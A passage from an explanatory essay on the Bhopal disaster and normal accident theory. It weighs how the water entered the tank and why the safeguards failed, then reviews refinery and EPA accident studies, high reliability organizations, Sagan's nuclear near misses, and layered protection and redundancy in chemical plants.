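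The vent gas scrubber, a tower in which caustic soda neutralises escaping MIC, had been on standby since October 23, so its pumps had to be started by hand. When staff tried to start them that night, the flow meter showed nothing, and the scrubber's operator refused to go outside and look at the pump without the supervisor, who would not go. Later evidence suggested that the soda had been flowing, but the scrubber could not have handled the release anyway. Ayres and Rohatgi give two conflicting capacities for it, the higher of which is eight tonnes of MIC an hour. If a third of the tank's contents stayed behind as trimer, about 27 tonnes escaped in two hours, or nearly 14 tonnes an hour. The Journal of Petroleum Technology puts the flow at four to five times what the designers had allowed for.

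Gas from the scrubber should have gone to a flare tower to be burned, but workers had removed a corroded section of the tower's pipe and not replaced it. The assistant manager ordered the flare lit, then learned that it was out of service. Ayres and Rohatgi consider this fortunate, because so much gas would have caused a violent explosion.

The water jets, the last physical barrier, did work, but together they could knock down only small amounts of gas up to 12 or 15 metres above the ground, and the MIC was escaping at 33 metres.

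The operator sounded the siren at about 12:50 or 1:00. After five minutes, staff turned off the part that the city could hear, following the operating procedure, and did not turn it on again at full volume until 2:30. The plant manager heard of the leak from the city magistrate at 1:45. Breathing through a wet cloth would have protected people, and Ayres and Rohatgi think that broadcasting this advice from a loudspeaker truck would have saved hundreds or thousands of lives.

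### How the water got in

In March 1985, the company's investigators proposed two ways water could have entered the tank. Workers had been washing pipes near the filters, and water might have travelled along the vent lines that joined those pipes to the tank. Or somebody might have connected a water line, by mistake or on purpose, to the nitrogen line that served the tank.

The washing theory requires several barriers to have failed together. Before pipes are washed, fitters should insert a slip blind, a metal plate that seals the pipe. The worker who did the washing said that nobody had inserted one, and the supervisor later found no instruction to do so on the maintenance sheet. Ayres and Rohatgi add that one isolation valve was defective and that staff had left two others open on a jumper line linking the two vent systems. The tank did not hold nitrogen that week, which also points to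 a leaking valve. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, the water probably entered where the nitrogen escaped.

Union Carbide came to prefer sabotage as the explanation. It commissioned a study from the consultants Arthur D. Little, which Kalelkar presented to a conference of chemical engineers in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (1988). According to the study, a disgruntled worker removed a pressure gauge and attached a hose in its place to spoil the batch. According to IChemE, the evidence for this was the missing gauge, a hose left running, altered log sheets and a general commotion during the tea break. It was circumstantial, and everyone on the shift disputed it. In *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility*, a newspaper report from December 1985, two managers at the plant could think of no other way for the water to have entered, but one conceded that there was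 "no direct evidence".

The technical argument for sabotage is that washing water would have lost too much pressure before reaching the tank. The Journal of Petroleum Technology treats this calculation as conclusive. But the result depends on which valves were open, leaking or blocked, and accounts of their condition conflict. Union Carbide also had an interest in a finding of sabotage, which might have reduced what it owed, while the victims' lawyers had the opposite interest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*, the company's investigators told reporters that they had been unable to promptly interview the people involved.

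In *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2024), Bloch and the process safety engineer Bruce Vaughen suggest another way the water could have entered the tank. They argue that trimer had probably jammed the tank's vent valve, which would explain why the tank would not hold pressure. Staff had to clean that valve to use the MIC in the tank. If they flushed it directly with water, and the next valve along was leaking for the same reason, the water would have run into the tank. This route is much shorter than the one through the washed filters and does not require sabotage. However, it is inferred from the state of the valves, and no witness describes anyone flushing the vent valve.

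The dispute affects how far Bhopal can support normal accident theory. If a saboteur connected the hose, the accident began with only one hidden interaction, between water, chloroform and steel, and everything before it is easy to understand. If water came through the vent lines, a maintenance job interacted with a storage tank through a path that nobody on the shift had in mind. The company's sabotage account therefore fits Perrow's verdict that Bhopal was not a system accident, although he did not base that verdict on sabotage. Either way, most of the safeguards were out of action before any water entered, so Bloch and Jung say the water's route hardly matters.

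### What the analysts concluded

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow wrote that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were all "clearly avoidable" because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in each case. He was applying his strictest standard for a normal accident, which Flixborough also failed. But an accident can fail that standard and still meet his basic definition, because a manager's large mistake can lead to an accident through an interaction that nobody anticipated.

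Ayres and Rohatgi come closest to calling Bhopal a normal accident, though they do not use the term. They doubt that anyone can know enough in advance about a complex chemical process to design a totally safe system, or that lawyers can meaningfully assign the fault to one party when a complex system fails. They write that the circumstances would have seemed "almost prohibitively unlikely until they actually happened". This is hard to accept in full, because the management failures they list include disconnecting the refrigeration against the manual's explicit instructions and omitting the slip blind, neither of which was obscure.

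Paul Shrivastava, a management scholar born in Bhopal, looked for causes in the organization and in the city around it. *Bhopal*, a Los Angeles Times review of his 1987 book on the disaster, reports his view that the accident was predictable and preventable. He distinguishes an accident, which is a technical failure, from a crisis, which develops when bad management lets that failure kill people. In *Political management of the crisis*, a later chapter published by the United Nations University, he argues that the causes of a crisis develop in an organization years before anything triggers it. A company expands recklessly, loses money, and then cuts staff, maintenance and stocks, which weakens several defences at once. He argues that managers should treat lapsed maintenance and frequent small incidents as warnings. Like Perrow, Shrivastava stresses interaction, but he includes budgets, staffing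 and housing as well as equipment such as valves.

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick argued in *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988) that people partly create the conditions they then have to respond to. In his account, top managers assumed that Bhopal was an unimportant plant and gave it little support, the workers became indifferent, and the plant deteriorated until it was dangerous. This helps to explain the crew's response in the hour before midnight on December 2. Because they expected faulty instruments and minor leaks, they could attribute a rising gauge to a faulty instrument and stinging eyes to a minor leak.

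Bloch gives the most detailed explanation. Union Carbide's standards required stainless steel for anything that touched MIC, because rust catalyses the formation of trimer. To save money, the engineers at Bhopal built the vent lines of carbon steel, which rusts. They had a reasonable basis for thinking this was safe, because nitrogen flowed constantly through the tanks and out along the vents to prevent fires, and this flow kept moist air away from the steel. Then the plant stopped using the transfer pumps, probably because they were unreliable, and moved the MIC with nitrogen pressure instead. To build up that pressure, operators had to close the vent valve, which stopped the flow of nitrogen along the vents.

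The vents rusted and trimer clogged them. Bloch and Vaughen think the blockage also created back pressure on the still, which sent chloroform into the tank. To clear the trimer, the plant began washing the pipes with water, which had not been necessary before. These pipes were connected to tanks of methyl isocyanate, which must never come into contact with water. Bloch and Vaughen quote the *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas Leakage* (1985), in which the Indian government's scientists wrote that the staff had accepted both the clogging and the washing as routine, and that the hazard of letting in water "was not appreciated".

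This sequence fits Perrow's account of complexity well. The nitrogen prevented fires, protected the steel and moved the product, so it was a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense, and changing it for one purpose damaged another. But Bloch does not conclude that such accidents are inevitable. At every step he identifies an avoidable choice that was cheaper or quicker, such as carbon steel or water washing, and he wants engineers to refuse such choices.

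Bloch also disputes a rule of thumb that would have excused the designers. Hazard reviewers often set aside any scenario that requires two independent failures at once, which they call "double jeopardy". In the Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal*, he objects that a failed circulation pump and a contaminated tank both set off the same high-temperature alarm. If the pump is not working and the alarm is already on, contamination can go unnoticed. A hazard table on the Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019) website lists seven safeguards that a circulation pump failure would defeat.

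Suppose, using invented numbers, that water gets into a tank once in ten years and the pump is out of order for one day a year. If the two events are independent, they coincide about once in 3,650 years, and a reviewer might reasonably ignore the combination. If the plant leaves the pump off permanently, the events are still independent, but they coincide every time water gets in, which is once in ten years.

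*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on lessons for artificial intelligence, rejects the idea that disasters such as Bhopal are freak accidents arising from inherently unforeseeable interactions. It argues that the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon", for social, political and economic reasons. It also cites Perrow with approval for the idea that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have removed it. These claims are consistent only if the people who knew of the hazard could not remove it or had reasons not to.

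### One cause or many

Tracing the safeguard failures at Bhopal to their earlier causes shows that they were not independent, though they had no single cause. If they had been independent, it would have been an extraordinary coincidence for them to occur together.

| Earlier cause | What the plant lacked on the night |
|---|---|
| Circulation pump seals leaked, and managers stopped the refrigeration | Cooling, the temperature alarm and perhaps the temperature gauge |
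| Staff moved MIC with nitrogen instead of pumps | A telling pressure reading, clean vents and valves that sealed |
| MIC production stopped in October | A scrubber already running |
| A flare pipe corroded, and nobody replaced it | The flare |
| Designers planned for smaller leaks | Enough capacity in the scrubber and flare, and enough height in the water jets |
| A level gauge read too high | Confidence that the spare tank was nearly empty |
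| The procedure called for a short public siren | A sustained warning to the city |

The first two rows are the best evidence for interaction. Unreliable pumps led to both workarounds, which together removed the refrigeration, the two readings that could have revealed the reaction, and the seals that should have kept water out. No one seems to have intended or noticed this combination. Bloch and Jung report that an audit team from the United States complimented the plant in 1982 on its creative procedures, and that the company rewrote the safety manuals in 1983 and 1984 to describe running without refrigeration. People discussed, approved and wrote down this change, so "neglect" does not describe it accurately. The Journal of Petroleum Technology article suggests that different people may have made these decisions at different times, each relying on the other safeguards, and that perhaps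 no single person knew they were all out of service.

The scrubber and the flare fit Perrow's verdict better. Anyone who asked could have learned that the flare had a pipe missing and that the scrubber was on standby while the site still held more than 80 tonnes of MIC. Both looked unnecessary once production stopped, but the hazard came from the stored liquid rather than from making it. This was an error of judgment about a simple fact, and explaining it requires no hidden interaction. Shrivastava's account of cutbacks also applies, since the managers of a plant that is losing money and about to close have little reason to hurry a repair.

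The limited capacity of the last defences supports neither neglect nor a surprise interaction as the explanation for the disaster. Even if perfectly maintained, the scrubber, flare and water curtain would have let most of the gas through, because the designers had never planned for a whole tank boiling off. Managers had let these defences lapse, but restoring them would have changed the death toll only a little. Better maintenance could have prevented the disaster earlier in the sequence, by keeping the tank cold or the water out.

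The public warning siren worked, and the staff followed a procedure written to spare the neighbours unnecessary alarm. Writing it that way was a bad decision about people, and it would have been just as bad at a plant with simple, loosely coupled machinery.

Kroll and colleagues are largely right about what people knew. Union Carbide's 1976 manual described how water in a tank of MIC reacts slowly at first and then violently. The 1982 audit listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major, and warned that staff were cleaning filters without slip blinds and that valves often leaked. Another part of *Rethinking Bhopal* describes a report on the Institute plant dated September 11, 1984, less than three months before the disaster. In it, auditors explained how cooling water leaking from a condenser could start a runaway reaction in the MIC tanks.

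None of these warnings fully describes what happened. The 1982 auditors worried that leaking valves would expose the workers cleaning the filters, and did not mention in that passage that water could flow the other way. They also reported that they had found no imminent danger. The auditors at Institute foresaw the runaway reaction, but at a different plant and with a different source of water. So some people in the company knew that water could destroy a tank, and some knew that the pipes were poorly isolated, but there is no record that anyone had connected the two. An investigator who calls the accident foreseen is connecting them in hindsight.

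The time available to prevent the disaster is another reason to doubt that Bhopal was a normal accident. Staff had six weeks to repair the flare while the plant was idle, and months or years to restart the refrigeration. Even on the night of the accident, more than an hour passed between the first odd reading and the runaway reaction. The process became tightly coupled only at the end, as at Texas City in 1969, and only because the tank was warm.

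Perrow was therefore right that Bhopal was not a normal accident, though for a narrower reason than he gave. Large mistakes alone do not rule out a normal accident, and the chain from pump seals to rusty vents to water washing is as complex as any interaction in his book. Bhopal was not one because the managers did not have to understand that chain. The manual required them to keep the MIC cold, and a cold tank would have slowed the reaction whether the water came from a washed pipe, a flushed valve or a saboteur's hose.

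## Comparisons across many plants and organizations

Accident reports, including the long record on Bhopal, leave out the plants where nothing went wrong. Few people have tried to fill that gap by comparing plants that differ in complexity and coupling. Frederick Wolf of Pacific Lutheran University, who conducted most of the direct tests of the theory, wrote in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that there had been "very few tests" since Perrow's book came out.

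### A complexity score for refineries

Oil refineries suit such a comparison because they have similar hazards but differ in layout. A simple refinery mainly distils crude oil, while a complex one also has units that crack, reform and purify the products. Wolf, Eli Berniker and two colleagues published a first test on the petroleum industry in 1999.

Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, describes how Wolf measured the complexity of refineries. He modelled each refinery as a hierarchy of process units, links and nodes. The links are pipes that carry raw material, products and wastes, and the nodes are the points where pipes and units meet and where staff monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. From the numbers of units, links and nodes, and his knowledge of refining, Wolf calculated an index of the maximum number of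 states the refinery could be in. Refineries that combined high complexity with tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow wrote that Wolf's 1999 study measured both properties effectively and that its results supported and even extended his theory.

Wolf's index addresses a doubt Perrow had raised about his own chart. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote a footnote in which he admits that he may have inferred an industry's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If so, the chart cannot be evidence that the two properties cause accidents. Wolf's index starts from a count of a refinery's equipment, which anyone can make without knowing the refinery's accident record.

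Size could also explain his result. Suppose one refinery has ten process units and another has twenty. If every release comes from a fault in a single unit, the larger refinery should have about twice as many releases. If releases come from interactions between pairs of units, it should have about four times as many, because twenty units make 190 pairs and ten make 45. More releases at complex refineries therefore support Perrow's theory only if releases increase faster than the number of units. Throughput also affects how many releases a refinery reports. US plants must report any release above a fixed quantity, and a leak of the same share of throughput is more likely to exceed that quantity at a busier refinery.

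Another difficulty is that, by Perrow's own estimate, perhaps only 5 to 10 percent of accidents in nuclear power were system accidents. If refineries have a similar mix, and every reported release counts as an accident, then doubling the number of system accidents would raise the total by only 5 to 10 percent. A sample of refineries could hardly reveal such a small difference. So if Wolf found a real effect of complexity, it probably works mostly through ordinary failures, for instance because a complicated plant is harder to maintain, which is not quite what normal accident theory says. Otherwise, system accidents must be much more common in refineries than Perrow supposed.

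### Budgets and slack

Wolf's later study of coupling, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), covered 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. It found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases. If resources made no difference, a relationship at least that strong would appear by chance in about one such sample in a hundred. The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. Wolf suggests that the process does not always require tight coupling, which may instead result from managers' budget decisions.

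This adds to the theory. Managers can reduce slack in supplies, equipment and staff without changing the chemical reactions, as managers at Bhopal did when they switched off the refrigeration. But a refinery that is short of money may also postpone repairs, so that pumps and seals fail more often for reasons that involve neither coupling nor complexity, and the relationship fits that explanation equally well.

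*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a paper on 70 refineries over the same years, partly separates them by controlling for complexity and coupling. Resource availability was still related to releases at the same level of significance, and also to workers' injury rates. Capital spending on health, safety and the environment was related to neither, which surprised the author. One possible reason is that companies spend most on safety where the record is worst, which would hide any benefit. Another is that new equipment is no substitute for experienced staff who have time to look into a strange reading.

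The injury rates are open to doubt, because a refinery could improve its record by contracting out its most dangerous jobs. Perrow notes in *Accidents, Normal* that petrochemical companies give some of the riskiest work during maintenance shutdowns to outside contractors, whose deaths do not appear in the industry's safety statistics.

### Accident records from 15,000 plants

The largest body of data comes from reports that the US Congress required because of Bhopal. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act made plants that hold more than specified amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals file a risk management plan and a five-year accident history with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry*, the EPA collected the first filings between 1999 and 2001 from more than 15,000 facilities.

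Paul Kleindorfer, Michael Elliott and colleagues at the Wharton School in Philadelphia analysed the filings using a method from epidemiology, the retrospective cohort study. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* describes how they took every covered facility, whether or not it had an accident between about mid-1994 and mid-2000, and looked for associations between characteristics such as size and hazardousness and the frequency and severity of accidents. The facilities without accidents provide the comparison group that accident reports lack. However, size and hazardousness are not the same as complexity and coupling. A waterworks with a large tank of chlorine is hazardous, but its process is simple. In Perrow's terms, hazardousness is closer to catastrophic potential than to accident-proneness.

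The filings are more informative about whether regulation helped. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) introduced its process safety rule in 1992, it projected that the risk would fall by 80 percent in the sixth to tenth years, preventing 264 deaths a year. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott (2006), in *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks*, report that Elliott found no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries from 1995 to 1999. Only the end of that period overlaps with the forecast years, but a decline on the way to 80 percent should have begun to show. In Europe, the rate of major accidents reported under the Seveso Directives, the European Union's rules for hazardous plants, had also not fallen significantly over ten to twenty years, and neither had their average severity.

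The EPA's summary of the project's final report, Kleindorfer and Lowe's *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (2007), describes a longer series, in which accidents became less frequent over a decade at about 10,000 facilities that the rule had covered continuously, even though economic activity and the level of hazard were rising. Following the same facilities makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out plants that closed or reduced their stocks below the threshold. Companies also report their own accidents, so a decline in reports may partly reflect a narrower view of what they have to report.

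Neither result is much evidence for or against Perrow's theory. He always held that most accidents are component failures and that companies can prevent them, so a decline fits his theory. A flat trend also fits it, but Rosenthal and colleagues have another explanation, that many firms lack effective systems for managing safety. They cite European guidance according to which management failures contributed to over 85 percent of reported major accidents. That figure, like Perrow's case reports, has no comparison group. The researchers recognise this and propose surveying plants with and without accidents to find out which features of management predict accidents.

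Even 15,000 plants may be too few to study the worst accidents. Suppose, using invented rates, that half the plants are complex and have two major accidents per 10,000 plant-years, while the other half are simple and have one. Over five years, the complex plants would have seven or eight major accidents and the simple plants about four. If the two kinds were equally safe, eleven accidents would still split at least as unevenly as eight to three about 23 percent of the time. Researchers can count smaller accidents instead, but most of those are component failures.

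Deaths are an even worse measure. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the US government calculated after Bhopal that 17 releases in the US in twenty years had the same catastrophic potential. None killed nearly as many people, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses was different.

### Organizations with few accidents

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte and the organizational psychologist Karlene Roberts, looked for organizations that ran hazardous systems with very few serious accidents. They called these high reliability organizations and observed them at work. Their best-known studies are of two aircraft carriers and US air traffic control, and members of the group also studied electricity grids and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

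The people they met knew their equipment unusually well. In a passage that Dulac and colleagues quote, La Porte and Paula Consolini write that staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and fear coming to believe that they have prepared for everything. These organizations could not learn much by trial and error, because a single error might be catastrophic. Instead, they studied small incidents and near misses closely. They trained constantly, and they backed up people as well as machines so that someone else could catch a mistake.

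The fieldwork also addresses Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. The Berkeley researchers reported that the organizations they studied combined both by switching between hierarchical and collegial authority (van As, 2001, *Authority structure and industrial accidents*). On a carrier's flight deck, for example, even a low-ranking sailor who sees a danger can halt operations. The commander is still responsible for the ship, but people defer to whoever understands the immediate problem. Karl Weick, whose account of Bhopal stressed the crew's expectations, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to summarize such findings as five habits of mind: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, attention to front-line operations, commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise over rank.

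All of this advice is plausible, but the researchers chose organizations for their good records and then looked for what they had in common. The evidence is therefore one-sided, like a collection of accident reports, which covers only failures. If organizations with bad records also trained hard and worried about failure, this method would not have revealed it.

The definition of a high reliability organization is also weak. Roberts proposed asking how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically and did not, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that most hazardous systems could fail at any second of the day, so almost every organization would qualify. Even counting by the hour, the test is very easy to pass. The Bhopal plant would have met it on the morning of December 2, 1984, just before the disaster, because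 it had handled its own MIC for almost five years, or more than 40,000 hours.

Dulac and colleagues also argue that these organizations do not contradict Perrow, because their systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled, and Perrow agrees about air traffic control. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how one sector can affect another, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft, and its procedures change slowly. If people know almost everything technical about a system, they are by definition not facing interactions that nobody can foresee.

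This argument is convincing for air traffic control, where anyone can check the sectors and distances. It would be less convincing if critics used it every time a dangerous system turned out to be safe. Dulac and colleagues expect safety on carriers to suffer in wartime because it has to compete with other goals, but they found no statistics comparing wartime with peacetime. One of their two examples, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes*, involved a cruiser, not a carrier.

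The difference in goals matters more for chemical plants. A peacetime carrier loses little by canceling flights in bad weather, since its job is to train crews. A chemical company exists to sell chemicals, and it loses production with every hour of caution. Berniker (2012), in *Complex Systems Failure*, reports that one oil company could not see how to fit Weick and Sutcliffe's habits into its normal operations. Berniker admires their work but objects that they treat failures as mainly human errors, though a complex plant can fail in more ways than any organization can think through, and that they ignore the design of the organization, as if people could be equally mindful under any structure. He had helped write the 1999 refinery study, so he came to this literature already persuaded by Perrow.

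Van As made one of the few attempts to study such questions in the chemical industry. He asked whether the way a plant distributes authority is related to how prone it is to accidents. He expected bureaucracy to reduce accident-proneness in some ways and inflexibility to increase it, and he found several significant correlations. But his definition of accident-proneness included mistakes, dangerous behaviour and attitudes as well as accidents and near misses. Such a broad definition gives a researcher much more to count, but the result is not a measure of accidents alone.

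### Near misses with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, compared the two schools using the same evidence. He searched the records of the US nuclear weapons system for accidents and near misses. This case should have favoured the optimists, because the system had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to put safety first, and it had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

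In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence and raised a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. The intruder was apparently a bear. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, the one that ordered interceptors into the air. With forces on high alert, the pilots believed that war had begun and ran to aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, until an officer found out about the mistake and stopped them. The guard and the pilots had all followed their orders.

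Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained such events better than high reliability theory did. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credits him with two additions to the theory. The first is that people in these organizations have a limited ability to process what is happening, so problems and solutions are often paired almost at random. The second is that groups within the organization pursue their own interests, so training was ineffective, people often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they drew made matters worse. Sagan also argued that redundancy can cause accidents.

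Sagan's evidence damages the high reliability school's claim that such organizations learn well from their near misses. It is less decisive on whether catastrophe is inevitable. Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take his cases as proof of good luck or of good defences. At Volk Field, for example, somebody did stop the aircraft. Deciding between the two readings would require knowing how many such alarms there were and how far each of them went. If a hundred false alarms all stopped at the first check, the defences are probably good, but if thirty of them reached the last check, the country was lucky. Sagan could not get that count, because organizations do not record every near miss and have reasons to hide some of them.

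### Whether anyone can measure the two properties

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, made the best-known case that normal accident theory is too vague to test. Sammarco quotes his complaints about "ill-defined concepts" and the lack of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. Hopkins also argued that few accidents fit the theory. In a later article he argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, because management failures, especially in passing on information, explained it well enough.

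Perrow can concede the second point fairly easily, because he said from the start that system accidents were a small minority, and a rare kind of accident still matters if it can destroy a city. The greater problem for his theory is that this minority excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the other disasters he called avoidable. If the largest industrial disasters after his book were all preventable, a government trying to prevent the next one would have reason to start with managers and inspectors.

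Hopkins was right about the state of measurement in 1984, but researchers have since made some progress. Wolf's index works only for refineries. Sammarco, who studied mining safety for a US government institute, wanted a measure for computer-controlled systems in general. He drew each system as a diagram in which an arrow joins two variables if one depends on the other, and took 15 measurements from the diagrams. One is the number of independent paths through the diagram, which equals the number of arrows minus the number of variables, plus two. Four variables joined in a chain by three arrows have one path, while the same four joined by seven arrows have five.

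He then ran an experiment in which 32 people used a simulated lighting control system for three sets of tasks, each in a simpler and a more complex version. Half began with one version and half with the other, so that practice would not favour either. Afterwards they rated how predictable the system was, how easily they could observe what it was doing and how usable it was. All three ratings fell as complexity rose, and five of the 15 measurements correlated with the ratings.

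Sammarco's study is useful because he varied the complexity himself, which nobody can do with working refineries, so differences in size, budget and management cannot explain the result. However, the study was small, and it measured opinions about lights in a setting where nobody could have been hurt. It supports the first half of Perrow's argument, that complex connections make a system harder for its operators to understand. It did not test the second half, that tight coupling turns misunderstanding into an accident.

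### Reliability and safety

Leveson and colleagues think that both schools have confused reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. A system can cause such harm even when every component works. The safety device at Seveso, for example, worked as intended. An unreliable component may also be harmless, such as a valve that often jams shut when shut is the safe position. Similarly, people can make a plant more dangerous by faithfully following a production procedure.

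This is a serious criticism of high reliability theory. An organization can make its staff extremely consistent at doing the wrong thing, as when the Bhopal crew followed the rules and turned off the public siren. The criticism is less serious for Perrow. He defines a system accident by the interaction of failures, which excludes accidents in which nothing failed, but he counts faulty designs and procedures as failures, so he could classify most of Leveson's examples as design failures.

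Leveson and colleagues also test Perrow's chart against the accident records of whole industries, and think it predicts them poorly. Nuclear weapons and commercial aircraft are in the dangerous corner, yet no weapon has gone off by accident and airliners rarely crash. Refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, even though manufacturing is in the safe corner. Mining is fairly low on the chart but has a long history of fatal accidents.

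The example of refineries and chemical plants is a mistake. Perrow classed chemical plants among the dangerous systems, separately from most manufacturing, so a high accident rate there supports his theory, if it is relevant at all. The other examples compare total accidents, but his prediction was about system accidents. Miners die mainly in well-understood accidents such as roof falls and explosions, and he classed mining disasters as component failures. He could also reply that the accident rate of aircraft reflects decades of safety work and that some of the remaining crashes are system accidents. That reply is fair, but each such answer makes the theory harder to check, because researchers must sort accidents into system accidents and component failures before they can use the evidence.

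Leveson and colleagues' better objection concerns hazards. An accident rate means little unless we know what kind of accident it counts. Perrow noticed that bakeries transform materials, as chemical plants do, yet are safe, which he attributed to their linear interactions. Leveson and colleagues reply that a bakery, however complex, could not poison a town, because it contains nothing toxic enough. They would therefore compare only systems with similar hazards, and would score the design of each plant instead of assigning one position to a whole industry. They suspect that Perrow generalized from American nuclear power, where the reactors shared one basic design.

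Wolf had already done much of what they ask for by scoring individual refineries that handle similar materials. His results suggest that the two properties matter within an industry, but they do not support the chart's comparisons between very different systems, such as dams and universities.

### What would count against the theory

Perrow wrote in the same footnote that testing his scheme would require new systems, more rigorous concepts and varied placements. In a good test on chemical plants, engineers would score each plant's complexity and coupling from its drawings and operating rules before anyone looked at its accidents. Other investigators, who did not know the scores, would sort the accidents into component failures and system accidents. The analysis would have to allow for the number of units, the throughput and the hazard of the materials. If plants with high scores on both properties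 had no more system accidents than plants with low scores, the theory would be wrong about chemical plants.

The combined effect of complexity and tight coupling matters as much as the overall trend. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that simple, loosely coupled plants have one system accident in 1,000 plant-years, and that plants that are only complex or only tightly coupled have three. If the two effects add up, plants with both properties should have five. Perrow's argument implies many more, say fifteen, because each property makes the other more dangerous. A result of five would support the view that complexity and coupling are ordinary risk factors, and would remove the reason for treating the complex, tightly coupled corner of Perrow's chart as special.

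A record with no system accidents would be weak evidence by comparison. If Wolf's 70 refineries had had none in their 350 refinery-years, that would have ruled out only rates above about one per 117 refinery-years.

Predictions made in advance would test the theory better than explanations afterwards. Before January 1, 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail together and bring down the systems that depended on them. Some did fail, including cash machines, traffic lights and equipment at power plants, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded in *Accidents, Normal* that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". He may well have been right, though extensive repairs beforehand also helped. But he kept the theory by changing the classification, and if people can always reclassify a system after the fact, no evidence can count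 against the theory.

To settle the dispute between Perrow and the high reliability school, researchers would instead have to compare plants of the same design under different management. Perrow thinks that the structure of a system sets a limit that good organization cannot overcome. He would be wrong if the best-run plants had hardly any system accidents despite high scores for complexity and coupling, and right if good management reduced component failures but not the number of system accidents.

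## Design changes that loosen or tighten a chemical plant

Perrow treats a plant's structure as a limit on what good management can achieve, but engineers choose that structure and can alter it. They can add safeguards to a hazardous process or change the process so that it needs fewer. Adding safeguards is usually easier in an existing plant, but Perrow distrusts this remedy.

### Layers of protection

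Engineers put several safeguards between a fault and its consequences, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a study of the plant at Institute, West Virginia, sorts hazard controls into four kinds. Inherent controls remove or shrink the hazard, as when a company replaces a flammable solvent with water. Passive controls, such as a dike around a tank, work without having to be activated. Active controls, such as sprinklers, have to detect trouble and respond. Procedural controls depend on people, such as an operator who watches the level in a vessel and shuts off the feed. Inherent and passive controls are generally the most reliable because they need the least attention.

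The case for adding layers depends on multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities, which is valid only if they fail independently. Shared causes undermine this, as with the two temperature sensors on one reactor. Suppose again that two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, but that a tenth of each one's failures, rather than a twentieth, come from a cause that disables both. That shared cause then occurs once in 1,000 demands. Each safeguard's other failures, 9 in every 1,000 demands, coincide about once in 12,300 demands. Together, these produce a double failure about once in 900 demands, compared with once in 10,000 for independent safeguards.

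A third safeguard exposed to the same shared cause would improve this only to about once in 1,000 demands, whereas three independent safeguards would fail together once in a million. Halving the shared causes would help more than adding the third safeguard, because two safeguards would then fail together about once in 1,700 demands, the same rate as the sensors.

In layer of protection analysis, a method that dates from 2001, engineers estimate how often a dangerous event will start and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. They may count a safeguard only if it is independent of the others. A technical article from the Bhopal Medical Appeal applies the method to the MIC tanks at Bhopal, which had seven safeguards on paper. If water gets into a tank once in ten years and each safeguard fails one time in ten, a release would happen once in 100 million years. That is a tenth as often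 as the once in ten million years that a company might demand for a toxic release near a town.

However, the article treats all seven as dependent on the circulation pump, which failed several times a year. It therefore gives them no credit and estimates one release every ten years.

This judges the scrubber and the flare too harshly, because escaping vapour could reach them through the relief valve without the pump. Their lack of capacity is a better reason to discount them. The article also concedes that probably nobody would have analysed the tanks so deeply without hindsight. Analysts can allow only for the shared causes they have thought of, so the method reduces Perrow's problem of unforeseen interactions but does not remove it.

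### Sagan's case against redundancy

In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan gives three reasons why backups can make a system more dangerous. They can hide faults, because the system keeps running when one device fails and nobody notices that it now depends on the other. They add parts, and therefore interactions. They also encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

One of his cases is an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The air force had sent it to watch the early-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from an attack. A crash on the base could have cut off the radar's signal and looked to commanders like the start of a war.

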